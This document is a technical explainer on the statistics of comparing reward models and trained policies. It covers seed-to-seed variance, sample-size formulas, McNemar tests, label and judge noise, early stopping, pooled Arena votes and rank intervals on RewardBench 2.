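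Reward scores can vary noticeably even when only the model's final layer is trained separately. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) attached ten scoring layers to one partly trained reward model, froze everything else and trained the ten layers on the same preference data. The layers' scores for the same response had a median variance of more than 3.8 (a standard deviation of about 2) in every section of RewardBench they tested. The gaps between chosen and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the layers differed by more than a constant shift. Because the ten layers shared everything below them, this experiment captures only part of the variation between full training runs.

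### Two training methods and three seeds

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the random seed can determine which method wins a close comparison. Lin and colleagues trained reward models from the language model DeBERTa-v3-base on 99,926 preference pairs and tested them on 22,561 pairs with new prompts. Their methods included standard Bradley–Terry training and NormBT, which gives more weight to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. They also trained a second set of standard reward models with the same seeds, batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The means, differences and standard deviations below were calculated for this reference.

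| Seed | Standard | Normalised | Normalised minus standard | Standard, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74.32% | 74.53% | +0.21 | 74.33% |
| 17 | 74.88% | 74.90% | +0.02 | 74.74% |
| 29 | 74.55% | 74.49% | −0.06 | 74.90% |
| Mean | 74.58% | 74.64% | +0.06 | 74.66% |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The normalised method beats standard training with two seeds and loses with the third. Its average lead of 0.06 points is about a fifth of the spread between seeds. A researcher who trained each method once, with any of the three seeds, could have made any one of nine comparisons. The normalised method wins five of them and standard training wins four. The normalised method trails the second set of standard models by 0.02 points on average.

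The standard error of the paired difference is 0.14/√3 = 0.08. With only three differences, the 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, from −0.29 to +0.40 points. The data are compatible with a small advantage for either method, but they rule out a difference of a full point on this test set, assuming the differences are roughly normal.

Using the same seeds for both methods seems to have made the differences between them less variable. If the runs had been unrelated, those differences would have had a standard deviation of about 0.36 instead of 0.14. A shared seed can give both methods the same initial scoring layer and data order, so some of the random variation cancels out. But the second set casts doubt on how reliable this is, because the two standard models differ by 0.35 points at seed 29, more than the two methods differ at any seed.

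Larger differences show up even with three seeds. Lin and colleagues also tested APLOT, a method that adjusts the required score gap for each pair. It scored 73.78, 73.79 and 73.62%, which was lower than standard training with every seed, by an average of 0.85 points (95% interval 0.15 to 1.56). But all methods used much the same training schedule, so APLOT might do better with settings chosen for it.

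Lin and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling both the prompts and the seeds, so the intervals include variation from both. Resampling prompts alone would treat the three training runs as fixed. Resampling seeds cannot make up for having so few runs, because every resample draws on the same three seeds, and one in nine contains a single seed three times.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

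If σ is the standard deviation of a method's score between training runs and Δ is the true difference between two methods, the number of runs needed for each method is approximately

n = 2(z_significance + z_power)² × σ² / Δ²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_significance is 1.96 and z_power is 0.84, so n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ². The factor of 2 is there because both methods have noise. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed.

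Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to experiments whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes 15.7 × 25/4, or about 100 runs per method. The other values in this table come from the same formula, rounded up.

| Standard deviation between runs | True difference of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
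|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 points | 393 | 99 | 16 |

For the standard and normalised methods above, the formula gives about 320 runs each if the true difference is the observed 0.06 points. If using the same seeds reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.14, about 50 pairs of runs would be enough. Hardly anyone would consider so small a difference worth that many runs.

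σ must be the spread between complete, independent runs. Verma warns against replacing it with the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run, or with the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions, which answer different questions. A developer can also lower σ instead of adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version trained with 4-bit numbers had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. A lower spread is useful only if the developer would be willing to use that setup, since the result applies to it and not to the noisier one.

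### Why the formula is unreliable with few runs

The formula assumes that σ is known and that scores follow a normal distribution. With few runs, neither assumption is safe.

When researchers estimate σ from the same runs, the test has to use the wider t distribution. With three runs per method, a difference must then exceed 2.78 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. For a difference twice as large as σ, the formula gives four runs per method, but the t test requires six to reach 80% power. The table's figure of one run is unusable in practice, because a single run gives no estimate of σ.

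The estimate of σ is very uncertain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the paper's benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. To detect a difference of 5 points, the formula therefore requires anywhere from 4 to 482 runs per method. Three runs are enough to show that the seed has a large effect, but too few to determine how many runs an experiment needs.

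Scores may also form two groups instead of a bell curve. Two of the three Greek runs scored near 76, and the third scored almost 8 points lower. On Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, about 60% of runs clustered around a success rate of 0.80 and 40% around 0.09, so the average, near 0.5, describes neither group. The evidence for two groups was suggestive with ten runs (p = 0.07) and negligible with five (p = 0.38), so a developer with only a few runs would probably not notice the split. When scores split this way, reporting every run, or the share of runs that fail, is more informative than reporting a mean and standard deviation.

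A single run from such a distribution can be badly misleading. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported that training could not teach the agent this click, because the agent had succeeded on 0 of 14 attempts. They later repeated the training with five seeds and got success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. They also calculated that if scores varied by about 30 points between runs, a true improvement of 7.7 points would look like a deterioration in 33 to 44% of comparisons between single runs.

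### Why the spread is large in some studies and small in others

| Study | What the researchers trained | Measure | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reward models, standard and normalised | Pairwise accuracy | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Reward models | Accuracy on familiar data | 0.3 to 1.2 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Language model, supervised | Benchmark score | 4.4 points |
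| Verma | Language model, reinforcement learning | Benchmark score | about 5 points |
| Sahu and Pandey | Computer-use agent, stopping when done | Share of correct actions | 6 points |
| Sahu and Pandey | Computer-use agent, clicking the filter | Share of correct actions | 35 points |

The two studies of reward models have the smallest spreads. One likely reason is that a reward model only has to order two existing responses, whereas a language model has to write an answer, and a small change in how it writes can affect many answers. In the low-scoring Greek run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The seed therefore affected the answers' format as well as their content. The three runs differed little on other measures. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

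The effect of the seed also depends on the difficulty of the task. In nearly every run, Sahu and Pandey's agent learned to stop after placing an order, which left little room for variation between runs. The training was barely enough to teach the filter click, so the agent learned it in some runs and not in others.

Reward models with similar accuracy can still produce different results. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues differed by less than a point in accuracy but selected different responses most of the time. Policy training adds more randomness. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with PPO, using the average of their ten scoring layers as the reward. In 29% of the runs, a larger reward model scored the policy lower after training than before. When they changed the algorithm to constrain the policy where the ten layers disagreed,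 the variance between runs fell to about a sixth and the share of runs that made the policy worse fell to 5%, while the average result was not significantly different.

A few training runs may therefore be enough to detect a one-point difference in pairwise accuracy, while detecting a one-point difference between trained policies could require hundreds. Malik and colleagues found a tie among nine matched reward models, whose policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. If policy scores have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between runs, nine equally good reward models would produce a range of about 1.2 points by chance, the same as the observed range.

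The easiest precaution is to retrain one method with a new seed before comparing it with anything else. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this late in their project, after building five new sets of training data to fix what they took for a data problem. The gap between seeds was 7.7 points, larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

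### Reporting the best of several seeds

Developers sometimes train a model with several seeds and publish only the best result. This overstates how good the method is, because the maximum of several random scores is above their average. For normally distributed scores, the expected excess depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation:

| Runs | Expected best score above the mean | With σ = 0.3 points | With σ = 5 points |
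|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.35 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.46 points | 7.7 points |

If two methods are equally good and σ is 5 points, a developer who reports the best of ten runs will on average appear 7.7 points ahead of one who reports a single run. If both report their best run, but one has done ten runs and the other five, the expected lead is 1.9 points. In the three-seed table, the best standard model scores 74.88%, above the normalised method's average, and the best normalised model scores 74.90%, above the standard method's average. Either method can therefore be made to look better by choosing which runs to report. The same selection effect can inflate the top scores on public leaderboards.

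Choosing the best of ten reward models for use is reasonable, but the score used to choose it overestimates its future performance. Part of the spread between runs reflects real differences, and part is luck on the particular test. If each accounts for half of the variance, the selected model's true advantage over the average run is about half of its measured advantage, or 3.8 points instead of 7.7. A second test on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate for that model. The right figure for a claim about the training method is the average over all runs, with the same number of runs for both methods and every score published.

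## How many comparisons are needed to detect a small difference

Both training and the choice of test items introduce chance into a comparison, and a larger test reduces the part that comes from the items. A developer may need about 8,000 preference pairs, more than twice as many as RewardBench has, to tell apart two reward models whose accuracies differ by one point. A five-point difference may take only 300. The sample sizes below were calculated for this reference. Unless stated otherwise, they assume a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power and treat the reward models and policies as fixed.

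### Only discordant pairs carry information

Suppose A and B score the same 1,000 preference pairs, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 40 |
| A wrong | 60 | 180 |

A's accuracy is 76% and B's is 78%. The whole difference comes from the 100 discordant pairs, of which B gets 60 right and A gets 40 right.

If the two models were equally accurate, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With b and c as the two discordant counts, the statistic is

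z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0

This gives a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the gap between the counts. On the same data, that version gives z = 1.9 and p = 0.057, which is not significant.

With real data too, two versions of the same test can disagree about whether a small difference is significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two language models that differ by 0.46 points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. The ordinary McNemar test gives p = 0.049 and an exact version gives p = 0.054, so only the first is significant at the 0.05 level. Choosing the version before seeing the data avoids the temptation to pick the more convenient answer.

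A result this close to the threshold is also hard to repeat. If B's true lead is exactly the observed two points, a new test with another 1,000 pairs has only about a 52% chance of producing a significant result.

### How many preference pairs a test needs

When planning a test, we can score each pair +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the accuracy difference, δ. If d is the share of discordant pairs, each score has variance d − δ², so the standard error of the average over N pairs is √((d − δ²)/N).

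As in the formula for training runs, 5% significance and 80% power require a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for N gives

N ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

| True difference in accuracy | 10% of pairs discordant | 20% of pairs discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |

Doubling the discordant share doubles the number of pairs required. Kotawala checked this kind of formula on three real comparisons of language models by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size. McNemar's test was significant in 80 to 83% of the draws, close to the intended 80%.

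A developer can measure the discordance rate d before obtaining any labels, because two models are discordant on a pair whenever they score different responses higher, regardless of which response is better. Only the discordant pairs then need labels. To detect a one-point difference when d is 10%, both models have to score 7,840 pairs, but people have to label only about 784.

If the test already exists, the formula can be turned around to give its minimum detectable difference, approximately 2.80 × √(d/N):

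| Test | Items | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all pairs weighted equally | 2,985 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| RewardBench, Chat section | 358 | 4.7 points | 6.6 points |
| RewardBench 2, average of six domains | 1,865 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 160 | 7.0 points | 9.9 points |

The third row assumes that every domain has the same discordant share and, for simplicity, that each item in the Ties domain is either right or wrong. RewardBench 2 gives its small domains the same weight as its large ones, which makes it less precise. If all 1,865 prompts counted equally, the figure for 20% discordance would be 2.9 points instead of 3.5.

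Few test developers publish such figures. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 items for systems that route requests in twelve languages, is an exception. It uses a stricter 1% significance level, which raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.42. The top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of items, or about 12 items per pair of systems. The smallest detectable difference among them is therefore 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between any two of them (2.8 points). With about 26 items per language, the smallest detectable difference within a single language can reach 34 points, so the benchmark does not rank systems by language.

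### What pairing saves, and a mistake that halves the sample

Testing both reward models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise because neither model can score higher by receiving easier pairs. If A and B had each scored a different set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference between 76% and 78% would be 1.9 points instead of 1.0. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 6,900 pairs per model instead of 1,950 shared ones.

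The saving depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. If the correlation is ρ and the accuracies are similar, pairing reduces the required number of questions by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). In Kotawala's 40 comparisons among five language models on four benchmarks, the paired formula required fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), but Miller's formula for planning a test also assumes pairing, and Miller recommends paired analysis wherever possible.

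Developers can end up with half the sample they need if they adapt a calculator meant for unpaired data. In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30. The correct sample size is 1,028 pairs, which accounts for the variation in both models' results. A formula that accounts for the variation in only one model's results gives 736, and multiplying by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing reduces that to 515. A test with 515 pairs would have a power of about 51%, meaning it would miss the difference about half the time.

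Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to three common tools, including the R package pwr. This appears to be wrong for pwr, whose function for comparing two proportions returns 1,471 per group, which leads to the right answer after the adjustment. The mistake behind 736 is still easy to make with a formula meant for one group. Working directly from the discordant share, d, avoids it. Here d is 33%, and the formula above gives 1,028.

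### Win rates and the cost of ties

In a head-to-head comparison without ties, every prompt is discordant because one side wins and the other loses, so the share d is 1. A win rate of p then corresponds to a difference of 2p − 1. If we leave out the small δ² term, the number of decisive comparisons needed is 7.85/(2p − 1)². Ties add almost no evidence, so the number of prompts needed is this figure divided by the share of prompts that are not tied.

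| True win rate, ties left out | Decisive comparisons | Prompts if 30% tie | Prompts if 60% tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 28,000 | 49,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,000 | 12,300 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,120 | 1,960 |
| 60% | 196 | 280 | 490 |

Tie rates of this size are realistic for best-of-N selection. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models that shared their pretraining selected the same one of 16 responses 55 to 70% of the time. A program can find identical selections, so a developer can generate responses for 1,960 prompts and pay for verdicts on only the 785 where the selections differ.

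Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that about 50 examples are enough to find the summarization model people prefer, which seems to conflict with these numbers. They had people rank summaries of 100 articles, drew smaller samples from these and checked whether the same model still won. But some of the differences between the models were very large. GPT-4 beat StableLM in 79% of overall comparisons, and a gap of that size takes only about two dozen comparisons to detect.

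The closest comparison on the same news dataset was StableLM's 54% win rate over FlanT5, and it was the only one there in which a sample of 25 could reverse the winner. Shaib and colleagues report no reversals with samples of 50. This is surprising because, if the true win rate is 54% and the verdicts are independent, the wrong model should come out ahead in roughly a quarter of such samples. They also treat the result on 100 articles as the truth, although a 54% win rate on 100 articles has a 95% confidence interval of about 44 to 64%.

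*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reconciles the two views. For model pairs with many votes on Chatbot Arena, the typical margin is large, so a modest number of judgments is enough. When two models are nearly tied, reaching 90% power takes thousands of decisive judgments. The paper attributes the large typical margin partly to selection, since comparisons with a clear signal tend to receive more judgments.

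Machine translation researchers had the same problem earlier. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) studied 4,004 comparisons at Microsoft, each with about 1,200 human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to French, the comparisons could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points or more, but the median difference was 1.2 points. They found that most of the budget went to comparisons that ended in ties.

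### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas assume that each item provides independent evidence. But many tests contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. If B does well on one item in a group, it will probably do well on the others, so ten related items provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller compared standard errors that ignore such groups with standard errors that account for them, using results from Anthropic's models:

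| Benchmark | Grouping | Ignoring groups | Accounting for groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means the test is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. These ratios apply to one model's score. The ratio for a difference between two models can be larger or smaller and has to be calculated from the differences themselves.

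When groups are of equal size, the required number of items grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of items per group and r is the correlation of the differences within a group. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each of its 1,327 prompts, or 11,943 in total. If r were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.4 and the test would be about as precise as one with 3,500 independent comparisons. A developer can measure this effect without assuming a value for r by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, keeping all nine comparisons together, and seeing how much B's lead varies.

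How the questions should be grouped depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Kotawala examined the ten best language models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models differed by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. Treating each subject area as a group raised the number to 13,621, because the lead came mostly from particular subjects. The larger number applies if the researcher wants to claim that one model would also be ahead in new subjects. A claim about only these 14 subjects doesn't require treating them as a random sample, so the smaller number is closer to what is needed.

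### Errors in the labels

Label noise makes a real difference look smaller. On a pair with two responses, A and B are discordant because they prefer different responses. A wrong label leaves the pair discordant but gives the win to the other model. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, the measured difference is therefore

measured δ = (1 − 2e) × true δ

Suppose B deserves to win 60 of 100 discordant pairs, and 20% of the labels are wrong. B keeps 48 of its 60 wins and gains 8 of A's 40, for an expected total of 56. Its lead falls from 20 pairs to 12. Since d stays the same, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)²:

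| Labels wrong at random | Share of the true difference that remains | Data needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |

With 10% discordance and 20% label errors, detecting a true difference of two points takes about 5,440 pairs instead of 1,950.

Collecting several labels per pair and taking the majority reduces the effect of labeling errors. If three annotators each make independent errors 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the number of pairs needed falls from 2.8 to 1.6 times the number needed with perfect labels. But each pair now needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises from 2.8 to 4.8 times that number. Labeling more pairs once each is cheaper when labels are the main expense, but repeated labels make sense when suitable pairs are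 scarce.

Language-model judges add their own noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of a judge's verdicts changed when it repeated them at a high randomness setting. If each verdict varies at random from the judge's usual one, this rate implies that about 7% of the verdicts in each run differ from the usual one, which would raise the amount of data needed by a factor of about 1.4. The average understates the problem for close comparisons because the changes were concentrated in 28% of the questions. The paper recommends at least 15 repeated verdicts for these.

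When the comparison is between trained policies, sampling more answers per prompt also lowers the minimum detectable difference. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces it from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

More data cannot correct label errors that favour one model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge called JEV agreed with 87.5% of the original labels on 240 answers, and GPT-6 agreed with 86.7%. After people checked disputed labels and replaced 28 of the 240, JEV's accuracy rose to 95.8% and GPT-6's to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead. JEV's original lead was only two answers, so chance errors could have produced it, and the checks covered a selected sample. But if the labels in a larger test also had errors that favoured JEV, the extra data would only have made its lead look more certain.

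In the same study, people rechecked 14 RewardBench labels that conflicted with the judges. They agreed with the label on four, agreed with the judges on five, and reached no clear verdict on the other five. These results are weak evidence about RewardBench as a whole, because people also agreed with all seven RewardBench labels in a control group. But they suggest that among very accurate models, where few discordant pairs remain, a handful of wrong labels could decide the ranking.

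### Looking at the results early

If a developer tests for significance after every batch of verdicts and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, each test adds another chance of a false positive. With three equally spaced tests, the probability of declaring a difference between two equal models rises from 5% to about 11%.

Planning the looks at the data in advance keeps the false-positive rate under control. Wei and colleagues used three looks and required p < 0.0221 at each, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. They also tried stopping when p was above 0.5, because the comparison was then unlikely to become significant. In simulations based on the translation data, early stopping achieved the same average power with 990 judgments as a fixed test did with 1,200, or 18% fewer. The savings came from pairs with large differences and from comparisons that were unlikely to become significant, so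 small differences became harder to detect.

Some methods let evaluators check the result after every new item, but they require stronger evidence. On the MMLU-Pro data, Kotawala found that such a method needed 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at the end. It suits leaderboards that grow continuously, or projects like *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which collects human judgments on a pair of models until there is a clear winner.

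Continuous testing saves little when two models are nearly equal. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), tests of language models that differed by less than 1.2 points typically used the whole dataset without finding a significant difference. These tests needed far fewer examples when they could also stop after showing that the models were within two points. A developer who does not care about differences under two points can therefore finish much sooner for such pairs by testing for practical equality as well as for a winner.

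### A regularised reward model against a standard one

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. They took a standard training objective and added a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. This regularised model was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate than a standard one on all four sections of the original RewardBench. They then compared the two models in actual use.

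Each reward model chose the best of 64 responses to each of 2,985 prompts from RewardBench and 3,000 from the UltraFeedback dataset. In a third setting, copies of the policy, each fine-tuned on the responses one reward model had selected, were compared on RewardBench prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the results, and identical responses counted as ties. The regularised model won up to 59% of the time.

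To check whether length explained the advantage, they repeated the analysis on responses whose lengths differed by no more than three tokens, leaving out identical ones. This left 100 to 250 samples, depending on the setting. They do not give the exact number for each, so the table shows the 95% confidence interval at both ends of the range:

| Setting | Win rate at similar length | Interval with 100 samples | Interval with 250 samples |
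|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, RewardBench | 58% | 48 to 68% | 52 to 64% |
| Best-of-64, UltraFeedback | 57% | 47 to 67% | 51 to 63% |
| Fine-tuning, RewardBench | 52% | 42 to 62% | 46 to 58% |

With 3,000 decisive comparisons, a 59% win rate would have an interval of about 57 to 61%. Even if half the prompts had ended in ties, the interval would extend only 2.5 points to each side. Random variation in the choice of prompts therefore cannot explain the best full-sample result.

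The length-matched results are much less certain. The 58% rules out equality only if there were at least 147 samples, and the 57% only if there were at least 193. The 52% is compatible with no advantage or with one nearly as large as in the full sample. Wu and colleagues conclude that the regularised model still outperforms the standard one when length is controlled. Their data fit that conclusion, but a test can reliably detect only a true win rate of about 59% or more with 250 samples, and 64% or more with 100. To detect a true rate of 55% at similar length, they would have needed 785 decisive comparisons.

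The number of training runs is a bigger limitation. Wu and colleagues report no repeats with different seeds, and all three settings appear to use the same two reward models, so the three wins are not independent confirmations of the training method. They also trained models with several penalty strengths, and in one robustness test, the models with stronger penalties lost less accuracy. This makes the gain in robustness less likely to be luck, but it doesn't show how much the head-to-head win rate would vary between runs.

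The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, may also be a confound because it generated the paraphrases used to train the regularised model. A judge from another model family would be a useful check.

### What pooling human votes adds

In the Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, users compared the nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models, casting only about 190 votes per pair. On their own, 190 decisive votes are enough to reliably detect a true win rate of about 60%.

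No two of the nine policies differed by that much. On the Arena scale, the best scored 1216 and the worst 1172. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so a gap of 44 points corresponds to a win rate of 56%. With 190 direct votes, even a comparison of these two would have had only about 41% power.

Frick and colleagues could still separate many of the policies because they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, which adds indirect evidence about each pair. If policy A beats policy C 60% of the time, its odds against C are 1.5. If B beats C 55% of the time, B's odds are 1.22. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts A's odds against B at 1.5/1.22 = 1.23, or a win rate of 55%, even with no votes between A and B.

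Indirect evidence is weaker because the errors of two comparisons add up. When all the models are about equally good, 190 votes between A and C and 190 between B and C are worth about 95 direct votes between A and B. Ten other models can serve as C, and together they add the equivalent of 950 votes to the 190 direct ones, for a total of 1,140, six times the direct evidence. By this calculation, the experiment could detect a true win rate of about 54%, or a gap of 29 points. The published 95% intervals, about ten points either side of each score, suggest slightly better precision, possibly because tied votes add little noise.

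| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 |
| None (the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 |

The votes clearly distinguish the policy trained with Athene-RM-70B from the last three policies in the table, but do not distinguish those three from one another or from the original model. They therefore provide no evidence that training with those three policies' reward models helped. A four-point gap, such as the one between the Skywork-trained and Nemotron-trained policies, corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%. Detecting it would take about 59,000 direct votes.

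Pooling assumes that one number can describe each policy's strength. If users preferred A to C and C to B, but B to A, the indirect votes would wrongly favor A over B. Policies trained from the same starting model on the same prompts are probably similar enough for the assumption to be reasonable, and comparing the 190 direct votes for each pair with the fitted prediction would reveal any large violation.

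Repeated votes from the same people probably did not make the intervals much too narrow, because the roughly 6,120 users cast only two votes each on average. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also found that this kind of dependence hardly affected the uncertainty in its data. But the intervals leave out random variation between policy training runs. Frick and colleagues describe only one trained policy per reward model, so a second policy trained with Athene-RM-70B could score outside 1206 to 1226 even with unlimited votes.

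## Why rankings of many reward models change

On Chatbot Arena, several of the trained policies had overlapping intervals even with the votes pooled, so more voting could easily change their order. Leaderboards with dozens of reward models have the same problem. A model's score can be accurate to within about two points while its rank is uncertain by ten places or more, because so many other models have nearly the same score.

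### Nine reward models within two points

RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., ICLR 2026) lists 21 reward models in its table of top models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1, followed by LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b with 82.1. The nine models in places 8 to 16 score between 76.7 and 74.7, so neighbours are a quarter of a point apart on average.

The table's language models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adds new entries to its public leaderboard, *reward-bench*, so the order there may have changed since the table was made. Gemini 2.5 Flash was at the top of the first leaderboard in June 2025, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025), but it is seventh in the table, partly because newer models overtook it.

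How precise are these scores? If a reward model gets a share p of the n prompts in a domain right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here is the calculation for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scores 76.5:

| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.1 | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 41.9 | 3.9 |
| Math | 183 | 69.9 | 3.4 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
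| Focus | 495 | 90.3 | 1.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 86.2 | 3.4 |

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, divided by six, which is 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from 74.3 to 78.7 and includes the scores of all nine models. The three smallest domains contain 24% of the prompts but produce 85% of the variance, because they have the same weight as the large ones.

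The figure for Ties is approximate because that score combines two requirements and is not a simple proportion. Even if Ties added no error, the standard error would still be almost 1 point.

The first and last of the nine, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, differ by 2.0 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 1.7. All the models answer the same prompts, so a paired analysis would be more precise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, about what Kotawala's comparisons of language models typically imply, the standard error falls to 1.2. The difference is not significant at the 5% level in either case, and neither is the two-point difference between first and second place in the table.

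This shows that the benchmark cannot put the nine in order, not that they are equally good. Their scores were bound to be close because they are neighbours in a longer list.

### Testing many pairs at once

Nine models form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and a developer tested each pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would look significantly different on average. If the errors were independent, at least one pair would look different more than half the time. The 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested in best-of-16 selection form 6,328 pairs, so the same test would produce more than 300 false differences on average if those models were all equally good.

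The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 36 pairs, a difference has to exceed 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with a slightly looser one, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

Both corrections require more data. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons of language models multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.1. Without the correction, 11 of the 40 observed gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power, and the correction raised that number to 14.

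Even large benchmarks can't reliably separate some closely ranked models. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, more than six times as many as RewardBench 2, yet four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten were too small to detect reliably. Correcting for nine tests left that number unchanged. By our calculation, correcting for all 45 possible pairs would raise it to five, because telling the fifth- and sixth-ranked models apart would then require about 12,400 questions. If questions within each of the 14 subject areas are treated as related, the number is six.

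### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the range of places that a model could plausibly hold. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds one from pairwise tests by counting how many other models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, after Holm's correction. On a leaderboard of 21 models, a model with two significantly better models and five significantly worse ones has an interval from 3rd to 16th.

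With the simple standard errors above, this method gives a 95% interval of 3rd to 21st for the rank of QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which is eighth in the RewardBench 2 table. Only the top two models are significantly better than it, and none of the 21 is significantly worse. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the interval would shrink to roughly 5th to 18th.

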